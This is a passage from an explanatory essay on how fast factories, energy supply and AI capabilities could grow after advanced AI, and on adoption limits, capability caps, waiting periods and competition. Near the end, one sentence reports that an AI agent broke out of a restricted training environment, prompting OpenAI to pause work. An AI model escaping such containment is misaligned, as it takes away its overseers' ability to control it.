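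Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's second test predicts a fall, but the share that doesn't go to workers is still less than half. Manufacturing shows no sign of faster growth. Its productivity fell by 0.1% over the year and has risen by only 0.3% a year since 2019, so the recovery has come from other parts of the economy.

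## How fast could factories and energy supply grow?

If robots could do all physical work, an economy using today's production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Earth's energy supply could double perhaps six to eight times before copper, heat or land limited further growth. No such robots exist yet, and the world's stock of industrial robots currently doubles about every eight years. The growth of factories and energy supply matters for a technological singularity because a new battery or vehicle changes little until factories can make it in quantity and power stations can supply those factories.

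### People first, then robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this "industrial explosion" to start later than an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. Physical tasks are harder to automate than office work, and a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train.

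| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | A one-off rise of about tenfold |
| Robot factories | Robots | Doubling about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines built on an atomic scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold rise combines three guesses. AI coaching would make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the level of today's best workers. Better planning would make the average firm about three times as productive. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI would move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers.

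Ten looks too high, because twice as many manual workers would need more machines as well as more instructions. The figure for firms is also generous, because good factories have advantages that others can't gain from advice, such as their location. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and average factories. Since a good factory gets about 50% more output from the same inputs, this would raise an average factory's output by less than 20%.

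### Where the one-year doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar made two rough estimates of the doubling time of robot factories. One starts from US manufacturers, which own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines and add about $2.6 trillion of value a year. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. AI management might make the factories two to four times as productive, which would shorten the time to a year or less.

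Their other estimate starts from the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. Running day and night, it could do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the factory goes on making robots for years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, the number of factories would have to double too. Allowing for this raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about one year.

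MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple example with slower growth in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If an automated factory takes two years to build the equivalent of itself, and three-quarters of factories are building others at any time, the stock of factories doubles about every two and a half years.

Binder's calculation is the most thorough, because it follows the whole supply chain. He used US government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Steel mills, for example, buy machinery from companies that need steel to make it. Von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. The figures below, from the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assume that factories run around the clock except for maintenance.

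| Assumption added at each step | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers do all the work and cost nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The economy has to build the robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

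If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the 11 months in the second row would become 18. Different production methods could shorten all these times. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery, so it would suit an economy with cheap robots. With such methods and cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, Binder's central estimate falls to between four and eight months.

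Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be nobody to staff extra factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Today's industry also makes too few machine tools to start doubling immediately. In Binder's model of the changeover, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

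All of this assumes that robots can already do the work. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair. Binder does address the worry that robots won't be able to do every task. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. This works if people can learn the remaining task quickly, which is more plausible for packing boxes than for repairing power lines.

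### A robot for every person

According to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. To match the human population of about 8.2 billion, that number would have to grow 1,640-fold, or double 10.7 times.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 8.2 billion robots |
|---|---|
| Eight years, the pace of 2025 | 86 years |
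| Two years | 21 years |
| Two years at first, then steadily shorter | 9 years |
| Two months | 21 months |

The third row uses Davidson and Hadshar's estimate that robots become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. They think the number of robots has to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If it has to double three times, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, and the last full doubling takes less than three months.

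Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so they are a poor starting point for a general workforce. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made. Building a general workforce from that number would take about 16 doublings, or 33 years at two years each. But a robot that works nearly every hour of the year does the job of about four people, so two fewer doublings would be needed.

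### How fast have people built things before?

| Example | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Chinese industrial output, 1980 to 2010 | About 7 years |
| Robot production, average of all types | About 3 years |
| Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars | About 2 years |
| US military aircraft production, 1940 to 1944 | About 1 year |
| Computing power of Nvidia chips in use, since 2019 | About 10 months |
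| Rats in good conditions | About 6 weeks |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | Days |

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled four times in four years, largely because manufacturers converted car plants and took workers and metal from civilian industries. Output of a single product can grow this way for a while, but a whole economy can't, because it has no other economy to take workers and materials from. This is why Chinese industry as a whole took about seven years to double even during its fastest decades, while output of individual products has doubled in two.

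China is still the best place to look for early signs of an industrial explosion. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that 54% of new industrial robots go there. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel puts China's yearly solar manufacturing at 20 times that of the United States. Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months* describes a Shanghai company that made as many humanoids in one quarter as in its previous three years. Growth from so small a base is weak evidence of how fast the company could go from 5 million robots to 10 million.

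The AI boom is the closest recent case. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the total computing power of Nvidia chips in use has grown about 2.3-fold a year. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.35-fold a year, so the physical build-out has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year, doubling in about 16 months. That is close to Binder's figure for a whole automated economy, but the chip industry is small and could draw money and engineers from the rest of the economy.

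Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. Davidson and Hadshar use fruit flies and rats to suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Some bacteria double in under ten minutes, but they are too simple to build an economy. The comparison with flies is also loose, because a fly eats food that plants have already made, while a robot factory has to start from ore. Biology suggests a limit to how short a doubling time could get, but it doesn't show that machines can come close to that limit.

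### Chips and robot parts

Some robot parts would run short almost immediately. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that the current supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and exactly, would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, or nearly five doublings. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

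Chips may be a harder problem. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, because chip-making is very complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replied that making chips requires only a small share of an economy's equipment, so a larger chip industry could make up for slow deliveries. In the fastest-growing economy he modelled, data centres account for 0.5% of output.

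Chips could be a bottleneck even if they make up a small share of output. Another reader pointed out that extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips, might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand. If robots can run on older chips, limits on extreme ultraviolet lithography would slow the growth of the most capable AI more than that of factories. Binder's estimate also depends on AI needing about as much computing as a human brain. He accepts that growth could be severely limited if AI needs 1,000 times as much.

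### Electricity

In an economy that runs on today's solar panels, the power industry needs about 19 months to produce enough electricity to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use. The machine-tool industry needs about one month to produce enough machine tools to do the same. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, this makes energy the tightest bottleneck, and the whole economy would double about every 17 months. Fossil fuels would cut the doubling time to about seven months but would produce enormous carbon emissions.

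The 8.2 billion robots in the worked example would need about 11.5 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts), roughly three times as much electricity as the world now generates. This figure uses Binder's allowance of about 1 kilowatt for each robot and his central estimate of 400 watts for the computing that replaces one human mind. In his model, two doublings of electricity generation take six years, so the number of robots could not reach 8.2 billion in 21 months without a much faster way to build power supplies.

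Binder describes a solar power system that could double in between ten days and a month, counting the factories that make the panels. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material that lets them survive outdoors for 25 years, which is wasteful if the power supply doubles every few months. Very thin panels built to last one year could produce the energy needed to replace themselves and their wiring in about ten days. The design relies on perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips might take longer to double.

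### Materials, land and heat

The world uses about 18 TW of energy in all forms. The table shows how many times that could double before other limits apply, mostly using Binder's figures for the thin solar panels. A petawatt (PW) is 1,000 TW.

| Limit | Where it applies | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | An economy about four times as large | 2 |
| Caesium and iodine reserves | 60 to 70 TW | About 2 |
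| Identified copper resources | 1.7 PW | 6.5 |
| Added heat equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide | 2 PW | 7 |
| Solar panels on all land | 6 PW | 8.5 |

The early limits look avoidable. Electricity can replace oil, seawater contains iodine, and Binder thinks solar panels without caesium should be possible. Copper is a more serious limit, because by his figures the identified resources would run out when panels covered little more than a quarter of the land, although he writes that it would run short only after they covered most of it. Aluminium could replace copper in many motors and transformers, but would make them about 1.3 times as large.

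Land also runs out sooner than optimistic estimates suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that people could use 100 times as much energy by capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts. That requires turning nearly all the sunlight into useful energy. With Binder's panels, producing that much energy would take about 30% of the world's land.

Nuclear plants and power beamed from space would add heat to the Earth. At 2 PW, they would add about 4 watts per square metre, roughly the warming effect of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. Davidson and Hadshar warn that the planet would become uninhabitable if people produced significantly more energy than it receives from the sun, but serious warming would begin at about 1% of that. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so available land limits their growth before heat does.

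Growth may never become as fast as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, because only about eight doublings are available. To reach doubling times of days, they assume that the number of robots grows a billionfold, from 100,000 to 100 trillion, and that costs keep falling as it does. Mines, factories and power stations start from a much larger base. If their growth rate doubles after every three doublings in size, eight and a half doublings would shorten a one-year doubling time to about seven weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out this other equipment. Industry in space could keep growing past these limits, but it would have to begin on Earth.

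### The energy cost of computing

Computing efficiency has more room to improve than energy supply has to grow. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The servers in Binder's calculation use about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation. If an operation has to erase 100 bits, computers could still become about 1.4 million times as efficient, which is 20 doublings. Silicon chips may stop improving long before that, but even a few doublings would let the same power stations run several times as many AI systems.

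## Could slow adoption or deliberate limits set the pace?

Slow adoption could delay the effects of new technology by decades, but it would slow AI research inside AI companies much less. Deliberate limits could slow that research directly. So far, though, the most specific commitment by a leading company is to delays of a few weeks.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because a new AI method has to pass through several steps before it changes how people live. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each step:

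| Step | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

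Suppose a medical scanner takes two years to invent and three to turn into a product, and most hospitals then take five years to buy it and ten more to reorganise around it. If AI made invention instant and halved product development time, the whole process would still take 16.5 years, down from 20.

But a delay alone would only postpone a technological singularity. If AI systems invented ten times as many useful machines a year, hospitals would start to benefit from ten times as many a year once those 16 and a half years had passed. Slow adoption would prevent a singularity only if there were also a limit on how many changes an organisation can absorb at once. There probably is such a limit, since a hospital that needs ten years to reorganise around one scanner can't do the same for ten machines simultaneously, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

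Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This is the weak-link argument applied to institutions such as air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

### Electricity, computers and the first four years of ChatGPT

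IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* notes that electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station. The usual explanation is that factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work. Computers followed a similar path. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

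AI use at work is now common but mostly light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

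Counting users can therefore overstate AI's effect on productivity. Narayanan cites 2024 figures in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes people 25% more productive in those hours, total productivity rises by less than 0.9%.

These numbers fit the normal-technology view, but also much faster change. ChatGPT is only four years old, and if AI spread four times as fast as electricity, its effect on productivity would become visible after about ten years, in 2032. Unlike the makers of dynamos, an AI company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but reply that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

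### What the 2026 version concedes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed recursive self-improvement and thought the field was nowhere close to it.

Kapoor and his colleagues still think that human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. To test this, they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The rejections fit the contrast between mathematics and laboratory science in 2026, but this is a first result, and they plan to repeat the test with better models.

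Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether slow institutions could become faster. Sceptics may doubt that superintelligence would quickly cure most diseases, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could shorten those trials, perhaps by replacing some tests with simulations. If so, the pace of progress would be partly a matter of choice, and it might increase a good deal once better drugs were waiting to be tested.

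Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new AI breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the normal-technology view, because the view predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Evidence against it would have to come from AI's effects, such as a sharp rise in McKinsey's 37% figure or new kinds of medicine reaching patients within two or three years.

### Could AI workers go around slow organisations?

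A common reply is that AI workers could staff new companies designed for them instead of waiting for existing ones to change, much as new factories could be built around electric motors while old ones kept their shafts and belts. Suppose AI-run firms have 1% of an industry's sales. If their share doubles every year, they have 64% after six years, even if none of the older firms has changed. If it doubles every three years, reaching 64% takes 18 years.

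The shorter time is plausible for software, translation or online advertising, where a new firm needs little besides computers and customers. In many other industries, a new firm can avoid the habits of old ones but still has to deal with laws and shared infrastructure. A new hospital needs licences, buildings, insurance and the trust of patients, and an AI-run airline would have to use the same air traffic control as its rivals.

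AI systems can also work inside the laboratories that made them, where adoption hardly matters. In the scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation in a research laboratory, whereas in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI improves through repeated contact with real users. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as a central difference between the two. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which is why self-driving cars took decades.

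That argument is persuasive for driving or nursing but weak for algorithms and mathematics, where an AI system can check much of its own work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models solved famous problems in 2026 without any hospital or factory adopting them. An intelligence explosion could therefore bypass slow adoption almost entirely, but a technological singularity could do so only in part, because developing most physical technology involves trials, factories and customers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

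### Capping what models can do

If slow adoption can't restrain AI research, companies or governments could restrain it deliberately. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow AI development, and by September its chief executive wanted to use that option. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, though he added that progress would "still seem fast".

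In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different method in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies followed the rules and what would happen to any that didn't.

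OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommends it as a shared measure for safety standards. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss, and lower values of either mean better predictions.

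Writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in this one. It misses much of what makes models capable, companies can game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code, so a model can become much more capable with no change in its measured loss.

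Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, which on the earlier trend would leave about seven points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The effect could be smaller, because companies under a cap would move money and researchers into the kinds of training it doesn't cover.

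### A minimum time between models

Anthropic has chosen to slow the feedback loop. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026) wants the law to set speed limits too, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days.

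A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem is enough to rule out a mathematical singularity. But growth could still be extremely fast. The table assumes that training takes no time, that every round requires a new frontier model, and that each round doubles AI's ability.

| Waiting period | Most rounds in a year | Largest gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 67 million-fold |
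| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

At today's pace, a 14-day delay makes little difference. If a company trains a new frontier model every three months, the rule keeps each one out of capability research for about 15% of that period, and the previous model can continue the work. The rule would matter more if training became much faster. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

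Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, which is very little time to find and fix a serious fault. Legal waits of 90 days would total almost a year and a half.

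### Laws and local votes

A draft bill in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In Chan and colleagues' projection, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months of AI research being fully automated. If that automation happened on the day the bill passed, the government's powers might take effect too late to prevent the acceleration. The bill is still only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

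Local voters have been more decisive. On 3 November 2026, people in 10 US states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry on nearly every one, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected mainly to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of what people think of superintelligence.

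Restrictions like these could slow AI progress that depends on buying more computers, especially if they spread from towns to whole states, but for now companies can build elsewhere. A software feedback loop would be harder to stop this way because it could run on existing computers, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

### Competition between firms and states

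Even companies that want a limit have reasons to break it. Suppose two companies each decide whether to respect a limit. If both do, each values the result at 3. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one breaks the limit, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1. Whatever its rival does, each company gains by breaking the limit, so both break it and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3.

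A penalty of 2 for breaking the limit would reverse the choice, but only if somebody could detect the breach and enforce the penalty. This is a good argument for the outside evaluators that Amodei wants the law to require. Companies would also respect a limit without a penalty if they believed breaking it would probably end in disaster for them too. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of it. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a restricted training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

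A company that pauses falls further behind when AI progress is faster. If AI's ability doubles every year, a six-week pause leaves the company's rivals about 8% more capable than it is. If ability doubles every month, the same pause leaves them 2.6 times as capable. A company therefore loses least by accepting a limit before an acceleration begins, but that is also when the need for the limit is hardest to prove.

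No authority could collect the penalty between countries. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while working with China on AI safety. The controls could give American companies more time to be cautious, but if those companies are six months ahead, they can slow down by at most six months before losing the lead. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and some way for each country to check that the other was complying. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which would help in an emergency but wouldn't show whether either side was keeping to a limit.
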